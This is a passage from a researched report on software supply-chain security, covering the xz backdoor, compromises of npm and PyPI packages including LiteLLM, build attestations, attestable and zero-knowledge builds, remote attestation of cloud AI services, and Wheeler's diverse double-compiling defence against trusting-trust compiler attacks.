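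The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing the program. The instructions that extracted it and built it into xz were only in the release archive, a bundle of source files that the maintainers prepare for distributions. A rebuilder who started from the release archive, as Debian's did, would therefore have exactly reproduced Debian's library, including the backdoor, while one who started from the repository would have got a clean library that did not match Debian's.

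Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rejects comparing the archive directly with the repository, because honest archives often differ from their repositories too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers these differences a feature, since an archive can include manuals and ready-made configuration scripts that save users from installing extra tools.

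Malka proposes building the program from both sources and comparing the results. The manuals and ready-made scripts in the release archive should not change the compiled library, so if the two libraries differ, something in the archive has affected the build and someone should investigate. The proposal is for NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix. NixOS often builds from snapshots that GitHub makes automatically, and an attacker would have to break into GitHub to falsify one. NixOS cannot build xz from a snapshot at first, because doing so requires a tool that itself needs xz. It therefore has to start with the release archive, and Malka would build xz again from the snapshot once all the tools are available.

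Malka tried this. The two libraries were identical with a healthy version of xz. They were also identical with the backdoored version, because the backdoor installed itself only on the attacker's targets, Debian and Fedora. The libraries differed only after Malka changed the NixOS build to meet the attacker's conditions, and then the one from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. Malka admits that the check would not have detected the backdoor without this change, and that the article's title is "a little bit catchy".

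The match was correct for NixOS users, since their copy of xz had no working backdoor. The experiment shows that the method can work, but only if somebody runs it on a system the attacker is targeting. On Debian, it would probably have detected the backdoor weeks before Freund did. The method also needs software that builds reproducibly. xz built reproducibly in all 17 NixOS snapshots from 2017 to 2023 that Malka tested, but in 12 of them one or two other basic packages did not. The developers of the PostgreSQL database instead generate the release archive itself reproducibly, so that anyone can confirm that it came from the repository. This is more direct, but every project has to adopt it separately.

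Both solutions force the attacker to put everything in the public repository. If Jia Tan had done that, neither would have exposed the backdoor. Half of the backdoor was already in the repository, and no reviewer had recognised it.

### Stolen credentials and worms

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spreads by itself, moved through npm. It searched developers' computers for publishing credentials and used them to upload infected versions of their other packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages, and a second wave followed in November. The worm altered the published packages but not their source, so packages rebuilt from that source would have differed from the published ones. The attack on TanStack was part of a successor that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that this successor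 compromised over 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, one of them the AI company Mistral's Python library.

In 2026, attackers twice targeted LiteLLM, the library that connects programs to many language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains that such a library attracts attackers because it holds its user's access keys for every AI provider the user has an account with.

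The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their build. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the build had not fixed the version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised copy. All build steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived publishing credentials. The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so a rebuild would have differed from the uploaded versions. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the discovery to luck, because a bug in the malware crashed the machines it infected.

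Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and published a timeline. Malicious versions of Telnyx, another Python package hit in the same campaign, stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

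On 30 April two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, appeared on PyPI, which quarantined them within hours. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* concludes that the attacker probably used valid publishing credentials and bypassed the project's build service. GitHub had no release for either version, and the previous release had come from a machine with much older tools. A rebuilder would have found no matching source to build, which should count as a warning when a project normally publishes source with every release.

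After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their build, began replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, and worked on signing their releases. In October an attacker got past these defences. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when somebody at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key of an internal tool. The company quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, and later redirected the release process to a malicious repository. An account tied to a device in the company's office normally has to approve each release. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release more often, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.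 LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

The malicious upload appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The developers learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, though copies in another format remained available for another hour. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads and reports that the attacker was testing stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

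As with xz, the result of a rebuild depends on which source is used. A rebuild from the malicious repository would have matched the published package, while a rebuild from LiteLLM's public repository would have differed. On the day of the attack, Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the files in the published source package with the project's history. The files did not match the version named on the release, but all except five edited files matched a commit (a recorded state of the source) from about two hours later. One of the edits added a folder of malware to the finished packages, and no public commit contained that folder.

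The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in the legitimate release 1.106.2, so a program that only compared hashes with the repository would have flagged that release too. Singh could tell the two releases apart by reading the differences. Automatic rebuilding would probably not have helped, because LiteLLM now publishes separate compiled packages for each operating system, and the tools Dietrich and White tested do not build these.

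A short calculation puts a number on how little a mismatch on PyPI proves. Suppose that one PyPI release in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious release never matches its rebuild. Solarin and colleagues' program failed to match about 35% of the PyPI packages without signed records that it managed to rebuild, nearly all of them presumably honest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a release is malicious, given a mismatch, is

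0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.35) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. If only one honest release in 1,000 failed to match, the same alarm would mean a probability of about 9%, which is well worth an engineer's afternoon.

Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents with about 41,000 downloads a week, was compromised on 17 November 2026. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that a version with an added credential stealer appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC and a second one at 21:08, and that both were gone by 21:30. When the report appeared that evening, nobody had confirmed how the attacker got in. If the public source was clean, a rebuild from it would have differed from the PyPI versions, but this conclusion is provisional without a confirmed cause.

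An attacker can also leave the real package alone and get users to install a different one. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's developers distributed a component with the same name from their own site, and computers installing the test version of PyTorch fetched the attacker's package instead. A rebuild of the real component would not have matched the attacker's package, but it would have been simpler to give the installer the hash of the real file so that it rejected any other.

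### Would the warning have come in time?

The attacks on Python packages in 2026 lasted hours at most, so a rebuilder who published results the next day would have protected nobody. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version automatically. Most of the others presumably used a fixed version, often through a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package. A lock file keeps out a bad new release until somebody updates the file.

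PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, for example, three days. This would have kept the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework off a user's machine without any rebuilding. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them. If everyone waited, crashes like those in March might not happen early enough to warn other users, but PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan new packages and need not install them as ordinary users do.

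So for thefts of this kind, rebuilding adds fairly little protection beyond a short wait. The malware steals credentials at once from thousands of machines, and somebody soon notices. But the xz backdoor did nothing visible except slow down ssh, and SolarWinds's customers ran the altered Orion for months, so a three-day wait would not have helped in either case. A rebuild from the right source could have helped, but no outsider had SolarWinds's source, and the people who rebuilt xz used the wrong source.

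Waiting three days before installing a release also gives several rebuilders ample time to report, since most packages build in minutes. On PyPI, though, rebuilds of untampered packages fail to match the published files far too often for installers to require a match today.

### Attackers who expect a rebuild

The attackers discussed above had little reason to fear a rebuild. If rebuilding became routine, some would change their methods. The attacker who took over LiteLLM's release process in October had full control of the company's repositories and could have put the malware in the public source, where a rebuild would have reproduced it. The main obstacle would have been that LiteLLM's developers and users could see it there. Rebuilding would therefore probably catch a smaller share of future attacks than of past ones.

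Rebuilding is still useful, because malicious code in a public repository leaves a permanent record that anyone can inspect, while a file swapped on a build server leaves outsiders nothing to read. But this only helps if people read the source, which may not happen in a project like xz, which had one tired maintainer.

None of the incidents described here involved a compromised proof assistant, but this is only weak evidence that proof assistants are safe. Thieves have mostly chosen packages with access to valuable credentials, and a proof checker usually needs none. Someone who wanted a false safety proof accepted would have a different motive, and their attack could be much harder to notice. A checker that gave the wrong verdict on a single proof would not have to contact a server, steal a password or slow anything down, so the kinds of accident that exposed the March attack on LiteLLM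 and the xz backdoor would be unlikely to expose it. Rebuilding a proof checker would therefore be more useful than the incidents in Python packages suggest.

However, rebuilding the checker does not protect the rest of the computer. The October version of LiteLLM also contained a backdoor that let the attacker run more programs. If the engineers had checked the pump proof on a machine with that version installed, the attacker could have altered the result even if the checker's file matched every rebuild. Checking proofs on a separate machine with very little other software is a cheap way to reduce this risk.

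### Incidents and verdicts

| Incident | Entry point | Would a rebuild have differed? | What would have been needed instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build server | Yes, but only the company had the source | A second build in a separate environment, compared before release |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Package with the same name on another site | Yes | An installer that checks the hash of the expected file |
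| xz, 2024 | Malicious maintainer | No from the release archive; yes from the repository, on a system the attacker targeted | Builds from the repository or reproducible archives, and review of the test files |
| Ultralytics, first wave, 2024 | Build cache | Yes, with an empty cache | Release builds that share no cache with other work |
| Ultralytics, second wave, 2024 | Leftover publishing token | Yes | Revoking the old token |
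| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen publishing credentials | Yes | Short-lived credentials and a delay before installation |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token stolen through a security scanner | Yes | A fixed scanner version, kept away from publishing credentials |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Probably stolen publishing credentials | Yes, though there was no matching source release | An installer or registry that refuses releases without matching source |
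| TanStack, May 2026 | Build cache | Yes, with an empty cache | Separate caches for outside contributions and releases |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key, then the release process | No from the malicious repository; yes from the public one | Revoking the key, and approval that no stolen token can give |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Probably | A delay before installation; the rest depends on the cause |

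## What can signed build records and protected hardware show when nobody rebuilds?

Few packages have an independent rebuilder, and rebuilds of legitimate PyPI packages fail to match so often that a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. The builder can instead supply evidence of how the file was built. The easiest kind to produce is a build attestation, a signed record that identifies the file, its source and the service that built it. Special hardware and cryptography can provide stronger evidence, and the same hardware can identify the software that a cloud AI service runs.

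### What a build record contains

Three open projects provide most of what signed build records need. The in-toto project defines the format. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains a claim about them. The SLSA standard specifies that a claim about a build must cover who built the file, by what process and from which inputs. Sigstore issues certificates for signing and keeps a public log of signatures. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that the signature identifies whoever made the statement.

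Suppose the checker for the pump proof comes with such a record. The engineers' installer checks the signature, hashes the download, and rejects the file if the hash doesn't match the record or if the record lists an unexpected repository or build service. The installer needs neither the source code nor a compiler. How far the engineers can trust this check depends on who could have falsified the record, and SLSA grades builds on that basis.

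| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record exists, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

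A SLSA level applies to a single build, so a level 3 program can contain level 0 libraries. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had.

The attack on TanStack exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3. SLSA points out that npm's own records reach only level 2, although several reports described the malicious versions as having valid level 3 records. The attacker's code ran inside the genuine release build and took over its signing identity, so even a user who checked the repository, release process and branch named in the records would have accepted the malware. According to SLSA, a level 3 service would have blocked the attack, because it must stop one build from poisoning a cache that another build uses. SLSA is judging its own standard, but the argument is sound for this attack. Level 3 would not help against malicious source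 code, and it only moves trust elsewhere. On GitHub, for instance, developers reach level 3 by using a shared build procedure, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

A much simpler check might also have exposed the attack. Both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. According to SLSA, an alarm for this combination could have detected the attack within minutes.

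Build records work better against attackers who bypass the build than against those who get malware through it. An installer that required a record from LiteLLM's build service would have refused the malicious versions of March 2026, provided that every legitimate release had one. In October, a valid signature gave no protection because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the malware.

### What a public log adds

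With ordinary signing, a developer keeps a secret key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign files without anyone noticing. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer, who may be a person or a build service, logs in through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The signer signs the file, and the signature and certificate go into a public log with a timestamp. Anyone can later confirm that the signature dates from those 10 minutes.

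The log is append-only and combines the hashes of all its entries into a single summary, so anyone who has kept an earlier summary can detect a deleted or altered entry. An attacker who breaks into a developer's account can still get a certificate, but a careful verifier will reject that certificate unless it is in the log, where the developer can see it. The same applies if someone compromises Sigstore's certificate service and issues certificates in other people's names.

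This only helps if people look at the log. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go undetected "if no third parties monitor the logs", and leaves account owners to watch for certificates they did not request. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a 2025 redesign of the log that added outside witnesses to help ensure that nobody rewrites it. But witnesses cannot verify that a developer meant to publish a release. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature shows that someone logged in to a particular account, but not that the account's owner did so or that the file is safe.

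### Should users believe the builder?

Ludovic Courtès, the founder of the package manager Guix, thinks all this effort has the wrong aim. Guix resembles Nix, and its users can repeat any build or do without the project's binaries. In *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix*, Courtès (2022) argues that in-toto leaves in place the disconnected steps that make software hard to verify, then uses attestations to compensate. He says SLSA and Sigstore likewise rely on certification instead of letting outsiders verify each step. An attestation is the builder's claim about its own work. If the builder is compromised or lying, the signature may still be valid, whereas a rebuild by somebody else would probably produce a different file.

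Brian Behlendorf, a veteran open-source developer, conceded on a security mailing list in 2023 that attestation "is not proof", but he thought reproducible builds were as far away as they had been 20 years earlier. Courtès (2023) replied in *Attestation, reproducible builds, and bootstrapping* that 85% of Guix's 22,000 packages were already reproducible and that verifiability gives "much stronger guarantees".

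The main argument for attestations is that they scale. According to SLSA, everybody has to trust some platform, and examining one is slow and expensive. But once an engineer has examined a build service, a program can check every file the service signs, so the human work hardly grows with the number of packages. Rebuilding requires a second builder for every package. For closed software, it would also require the owners to show their source to outsiders or run several independent build services themselves. Adoption of attestations has been quick. Sigstore reports that by July 2025 the registries Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central had adopted signed attestations, and Nvidia had begun to sign AI models the same way.

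Courtès is right about the strength of the evidence, and SLSA is largely consistent with that view, since matching builds from independent platforms are one way to meet its requirements. The argument from scale is hard to rebut for PyPI, but it is much weaker for a proof checker, which should be far easier to rebuild.

In May 2026, in an exchange among developers of Apache Commons, a collection of Java libraries, Piotr Karwasz argued that an attestation, or signed build record, lets users decide whether to trust a file before anyone has rebuilt it. Bourg (2026) answered that the people who vote on a release could rebuild it when they vote and report their hashes. Karwasz admitted that no program yet did anything with the records beyond verifying them, and Bourg called the approach "a lot of paperwork for little benefit". Karwasz also expects rebuilders to use the records as instructions,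 which could make rebuilding easier and prevent many mismatches. But SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the tools and libraries used, so a rebuilder may still have to guess.

### Building inside protected hardware

Someone who controls a build service can sign false records. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, propose a design, developed in Cambridge and Linz, in which users need not trust the service. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware also provides remote attestation, a signed statement of which software the environment has loaded. A build has five steps:

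1. The service starts a new protected environment from a public disk image. The image is open source, so anyone can work out which hash the hardware should sign.
2. A small supervising program opens a sandbox inside the environment, and a program in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions.
3. The supervisor stores the hash of this download before any of the project's own code runs. It accepts the hash only once, so malicious build code cannot replace it later.
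4. The build runs in the sandbox, and the supervisor receives the hash of the finished file.
5. The hardware signs the hashes of the disk image, the source and the finished file together. The service publishes the signed statement in a log and destroys the environment.

The SolarWinds intruder swapped a source file during the build. A similar intruder could not do this from outside the protected environment, and changing the disk image instead would change its hash.

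The build doesn't have to be deterministic, and developers usually change fewer than 10 lines of configuration. Hugenroth and colleagues tested their prototype on software including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that were still unreproducible. Starting the environment took about 42 seconds, though a service could hide most of that by keeping environments ready. Not counting start-up time, eleven builds in a row took 1 hour 34 minutes instead of 1 hour 22, or 14% longer. With a stricter sandbox, they took 62% longer. These delays are small enough for most projects.

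The larger drawback is that users have to trust the hardware vendor. The researchers used the protocol-checking tool Tamarin to prove that an attacker cannot alter the source, the disk image or the finished file undetected, but the proof assumes that the hardware works. Researchers have repeatedly broken some of the protections of such hardware, including newer designs, by observing side effects of its operation or interfering with its memory. The prototype also runs on Amazon's own Nitro hardware in Amazon's cloud, so its users still have to trust their cloud company. With processors from AMD or Intel, the hardware vendor and the cloud company could be separate companies.

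Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from three vendors. If the three resulting files match, the user needs only one of the vendors to be trustworthy, and doesn't have to know which. This would be stronger than reproducible or attestable builds alone, but it doesn't work for packages that can't be built reproducibly, which are the ones that most need attestable builds.

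Closed software may benefit more than open-source software. SolarWinds could have given customers evidence that Orion was built from source code an auditor had read, without showing them the code. Customers would still have had to trust the auditor and the compiler in the disk image.

The design can also attest to results other than binaries, such as a security scan or a benchmark score. It could do the same for the checker's verdict on the pump proof. The hardware would sign the verdict together with the hashes of the checker and the proof. The signature would be evidence that the right program ran and that nobody altered its answer afterwards, but not that the checker is free of bugs.

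### Proving that the compiler ran

Cryptography could in principle replace trust in the hardware vendor. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which simulates a simple processor and produces a proof that it ran a program correctly. The virtual machine records every instruction, register update and memory access. It then encodes the record as a system of polynomial equations that can be satisfied only if every step obeys the processor's rules. The proof convinces a verifier that a solution exists, without the verifier repeating the computation. It also ties the compiled output to the hashes of the source and the compiler. ("Zero-knowledge" refers to an optional ability to hide the details of the computation, which this use doesn't require.)

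The prototype uses ChibiCC, an educational C compiler of about 10,000 lines. Ron and Monperrus tested it on 200 randomly generated programs and on 52 source files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. They chose the source files by hand to avoid features that ChibiCC cannot handle.

| Median | Random programs | OpenSSL files | libsodium files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
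| Compilation with proof | 78.9 s | 80.6 s | 82.3 s |
| Checking the proof | 49.9 s | 48.6 s | 48.8 s |
| Size of the proof | 2.8 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

The largest random program was 83 kilobytes and had a proof of about 114 megabytes. The slowest compilation took over 16 minutes. The median time for the random programs rose by a factor of about 8,600. With the same slowdown, Clang's 54-minute build would take more than ten months on the same machine.

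Ron and Monperrus stress that checking a proof is faster than producing it, but anyone with the source and the compiler could recompile one of these files in a few thousandths of a second instead of spending 49 seconds on the proof. The method could be useful for people who can't run the compiler, or for much larger programs, because the checking time grew only slightly with program size. The proof also covers only the steps up to assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. It doesn't cover the programs that turn assembly code into a finished binary.

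In the researchers' tests, verification failed whenever they changed the compiler, source or output, or reused a proof for a different file. This is evidence that the prototype compares the right hashes. The researchers assume that the proof system is sound and that the virtual machine encodes the processor's rules correctly, and these tests are not evidence for either assumption.

### AI services that identify their software

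Users of a cloud AI service have no program file to hash, because the software runs on the operator's computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* observes that outsiders generally cannot check an operator's promise not to log certain data, and that an update might break the promise without researchers noticing. Remote attestation can partly solve this. The user's device sends the service a new challenge each time, which stops the operator from replaying an old answer. The server's hardware signs the challenge together with hashes of the software it has loaded. The device then checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved releases.

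Outsiders can't tell what software does from its hash alone. They also need the published binary with that hash and a way to connect that binary to source code they can read. A reproducible build provides that connection, while a build record is weaker evidence of it. Without either, outsiders need specialists to analyse the binary itself, which is slow.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's device, provides the first connection but little of the second. In a 2024 announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised that devices would send data only to computers that could attest to "running publicly listed software". The list is an append-only log. If the hardware and the device's software work as intended, Apple cannot secretly send one user's requests to a computer running modified software.

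According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), outsiders can download the binaries of each release, check the log for consistency, and start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, where they can run demonstration models and debug the software. Apple adapted the kernel and boot process for this virtual machine, so it is not an exact copy of a server. Apple also offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

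Apple has published source code only for "certain key components", under a limited-use licence. These components include the code that creates and checks the attestations and the program that filters the servers' logs. Outsiders can read this code, but they cannot rebuild a complete release from it and compare the result with the hash in the transparency log. For the rest of the software, they depend on Apple's description and on what researchers find in the binaries.

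In June 2026 Apple announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Apple supplements the protected hardware with an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it also bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor should not be able to fake an attestation alone. In the announcement, Apple promises to publish all the binaries but doesn't promise complete source code or reproducible builds. The protections were due to arrive gradually during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide would follow later in the year.

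InfoQ reports that Google is also previewing protected virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs. Other companies could use these machines to offer attested AI services, but users of those services would still need to know which software the hashes identify.

If the pump's controller had suitable hardware, the engineers could use remote attestation to confirm that it had loaded the binary they approved, and to detect a later replacement when they next checked. They also have the controller's source, so they could rebuild the binary and compare hashes, which users of Apple's service cannot do for a complete release.

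## What if the compiler itself has been tampered with?

Engineers who rebuild the pump's controller and compare hashes still depend on the compiler they use. Protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a compiler with a certain hash ran, but not that it translates source code faithfully. In a trusting-trust attack, a compromised compiler inserts hidden code into its output, including later versions of itself, and leaves no trace in the source. David A. Wheeler described a defense against this attack. Schneier (2006) discussed Wheeler's paper in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, where he gave the common view of the attack as "everyone knows that there's no defense".

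### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

In 1974 the US Air Force published an evaluation of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer and was then the most secure on the market. In *Thirty Years Later*, the evaluators, Karger and Schell (2002), recall that besides looking for flaws, they planted a trap door, hidden code that lets an intruder in, on the development machine at MIT to see whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would notice. Honeywell did not, and delivered the trap door to a computer in the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had made it harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. It came to light about a year after the evaluation was published, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors, another customer.

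The trap doors in the evaluation were changes to binaries, so customers could in principle remove them by recompiling the system from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code for this purpose. Karger and Schell pointed out that a compromised compiler could defeat this remedy by adding trap doors whenever it compiled the operating system. The compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the system's core, was itself written in PL/I, so a compromised copy could also recognise its own source and pass the same ability on to the next compiler. A US government standard later addressed this risk by requiring developers of its most secure class of systems to compile new versions with a compiler kept under strict control.

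Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, turned the idea into a working compiler. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), and credited an "unknown Air Force document", a copy of which Karger and Schell later supplied. Thompson's compiler recognised the Unix login program and added a secret way in. It also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays a binary's machine instructions in readable form, so that anyone who inspected the binary would see nothing wrong.

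Another group at Bell Labs used the compiler. Thompson wrote in 2021 that a bug had made it one byte longer with every recompilation, and that the group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself. He was not sure they ever realised what it was. On *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler has corrected the usual account, repeated for years, that nobody in the group ever noticed. The compiler never left Bell Labs.

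### How clean source gives a tampered binary

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and compile each version with an earlier one. Suppose an attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source, compiles it once and then restores the original source. One rule inserts hidden code whenever the compiler translates a chosen program, such as the login program. The other inserts both rules whenever the compiler translates its own source. Reviewers can now read every line of the source without finding either rule, but anyone who compiles it with the tampered binary gets another tampered binary.

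Reproducible builds do not help if every rebuilder starts with the same tampered compiler binary, because they all get the same hidden code. The standard self-test for compilers also fails. Developers compile the compiler with itself, compile it again with the result, and check that the two binaries are identical. A tampered compiler passes because it copies its hidden code into each new binary.

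The dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) explains why several other remedies fall short. Reading a modern compiler's machine code by hand would take so long that the compiler would have changed before anyone finished. Accepting only source code doesn't solve the problem, because users still need a compiler to do anything with it. Compiling the same source with two different compilers and comparing the results isn't enough either, because two untampered compilers normally produce different machine code, and no program can determine in general whether two binaries behave alike.

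### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a way around this last difficulty in a few sentences posted online in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, tried it out for a conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), and proved it correct in the dissertation. In Wheeler's notation, cA is the binary of the suspect compiler, sA is the source code it supposedly came from, and cT is the binary of a second compiler. The expression compile(s, c) stands for the binary that compiler c produces from source s. In the simplest case, the developers made cA by compiling sA with an earlier build of the same source, and the test has four steps:

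1. Compile sA with the suspect compiler and check that the result is cA again. If it isn't, the tester has the wrong source, settings or libraries, and has to find out which before going on.
2. Compile sA with the second compiler: stage1 = compile(sA, cT).
3. Compile sA again, this time with the result: stage2 = compile(sA, stage1).
4. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

The files stage1 and cA will almost certainly differ, because two unrelated compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of sA, they must behave alike. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers turn a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into two different binaries, and both binaries print 4. Here the program is a compiler, its input is sA, and its output is another binary. The first step confirmed that the suspect compiler produces cA when given sA. So stage1 must also produce cA when given sA, which means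 stage2 = cA.

If cA contains the two hidden rules and cT does not, then stage1 won't have them, because cT compiled it from clean source. Stage2 won't have them either, so the comparison fails. To make it pass, the attacker would have had to put a matching attack into cT as well.

Many compilers have a parent with different source code, such as the previous release. In that case, the tester compiles the parent's source, sP, in the second step, so stage1 = compile(sP, cT). The third step is unchanged. The 2005 paper did not cover this case.

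### What the test assumes and what Wheeler proved

The title of the dissertation promises to counter the attack "fully", but the abstract makes the conclusion depend on "certain other assumptions". (Wheeler admits that the word was partly a way to tell the dissertation from the earlier paper.) The main assumptions are these:

- **Determinism.** The compiler that sP describes gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The second compiler need not be deterministic.
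- **Matching source.** The tester has the real source of the suspect compiler and its parent, together with the settings and libraries that the developers used.
- **A capable second compiler.** It translates sP correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that sP uses.
- **No matching subversion.** The second compiler, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files contain no hidden code that affects these particular compilations. They may be slow, and even malicious in other ways.

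Wheeler's dissertation defence slides, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (2009), summarise three formal proofs. A program called Prover9 found the proofs, and a separate program, Ivy, checked them.

The first proof shows that if stage2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA prescribes. It has 19 steps and rests on five assumptions, three of which are definitions. The other two are that the second compiler translates sP accurately, and that sP describes a compiler that would translate sA accurately. Determinism is not one of the assumptions. The proof doesn't rule out malicious code in sA, and it assumes that sP is trustworthy, so somebody still has to read the source.

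The second proof is the first to require determinism. It shows that the two files will be equal if nine assumptions hold. One of these is that the parent's binary corresponds to its source, which the third proof derives for a parent produced by a compiler that had not been tampered with. If the files differ, at least one of the nine assumptions is false, but the tester may not know which. The cause could be an attack or a stray timestamp.

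This makes a match much more informative than a mismatch. If the files are equal, a tampered cA could have gone undetected only if an assumption of the first proof is false, most plausibly because somebody put a corresponding attack into the second compiler. No proof can establish whether that has happened in a given case. Wheeler compares a successful test to legal proof rather than mathematical proof.

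A match also covers only one binary, identified by its hash, so testers have to repeat the test for every release. A match is not evidence that the compiler's developers mean well. In 2016, programmers discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a usage-reporting service to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says the test could not typically detect this.

### Trials on real compilers

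Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger compiler GCC as cT. At first, stage2 and the suspect binary differed in two ways, neither caused by tampering. A bug in how tcc handled small negative numbers made a tcc compiled by tcc generate longer instructions than necessary, while a tcc compiled by GCC generated the short ones. Also, tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots and left whatever was already in memory in the last two bytes. After Wheeler worked around both problems, stage2 and the suspect binary were identical.

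The next trial used two small Lisp compilers from Wolfgang Goerigk's earlier research, one correct and one deliberately corrupted to carry out a trusting-trust attack. The corrupted compiler translated an ordinary factorial program correctly and passed the self-test because it reproduced itself from the clean source, but it gave a different result for a login program. With an independent Lisp system as cT, the result matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. When Wheeler listed the differences between the two files, the extra code referred to the login program, which a correct compiler would not need to do.

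Only this trial included an attack to find. Goerigk's compilers are tiny, and the corrupted one was not designed to evade this kind of test. The result confirms the reasoning, but it gives little evidence of how often the test would succeed against a skilled attacker who expected it.

Wheeler tried the method on GCC to find out whether it works for a compiler of industrial size. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, had hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how its developers built it. Wheeler instead built a new binary of the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 and recorded everything that went into it. The second compiler was Intel's, which shares no ancestry with GCC. The first attempts failed because of a folder name in the binary, a standard command whose meaning had changed, and a library that GCC's build procedure did not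 rebuild. Once Wheeler had dealt with these problems, the files were identical.

The trial showed that the method can work on a large compiler, but it provided no evidence about any copy of GCC that people had downloaded. Wheeler also did not test the assembler or the linker, two programs that finish a compiler's work, and either could contain an attack. A tester could in principle include them by treating them as part of the compiler, but would also need their source code.

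### The Go toolchain

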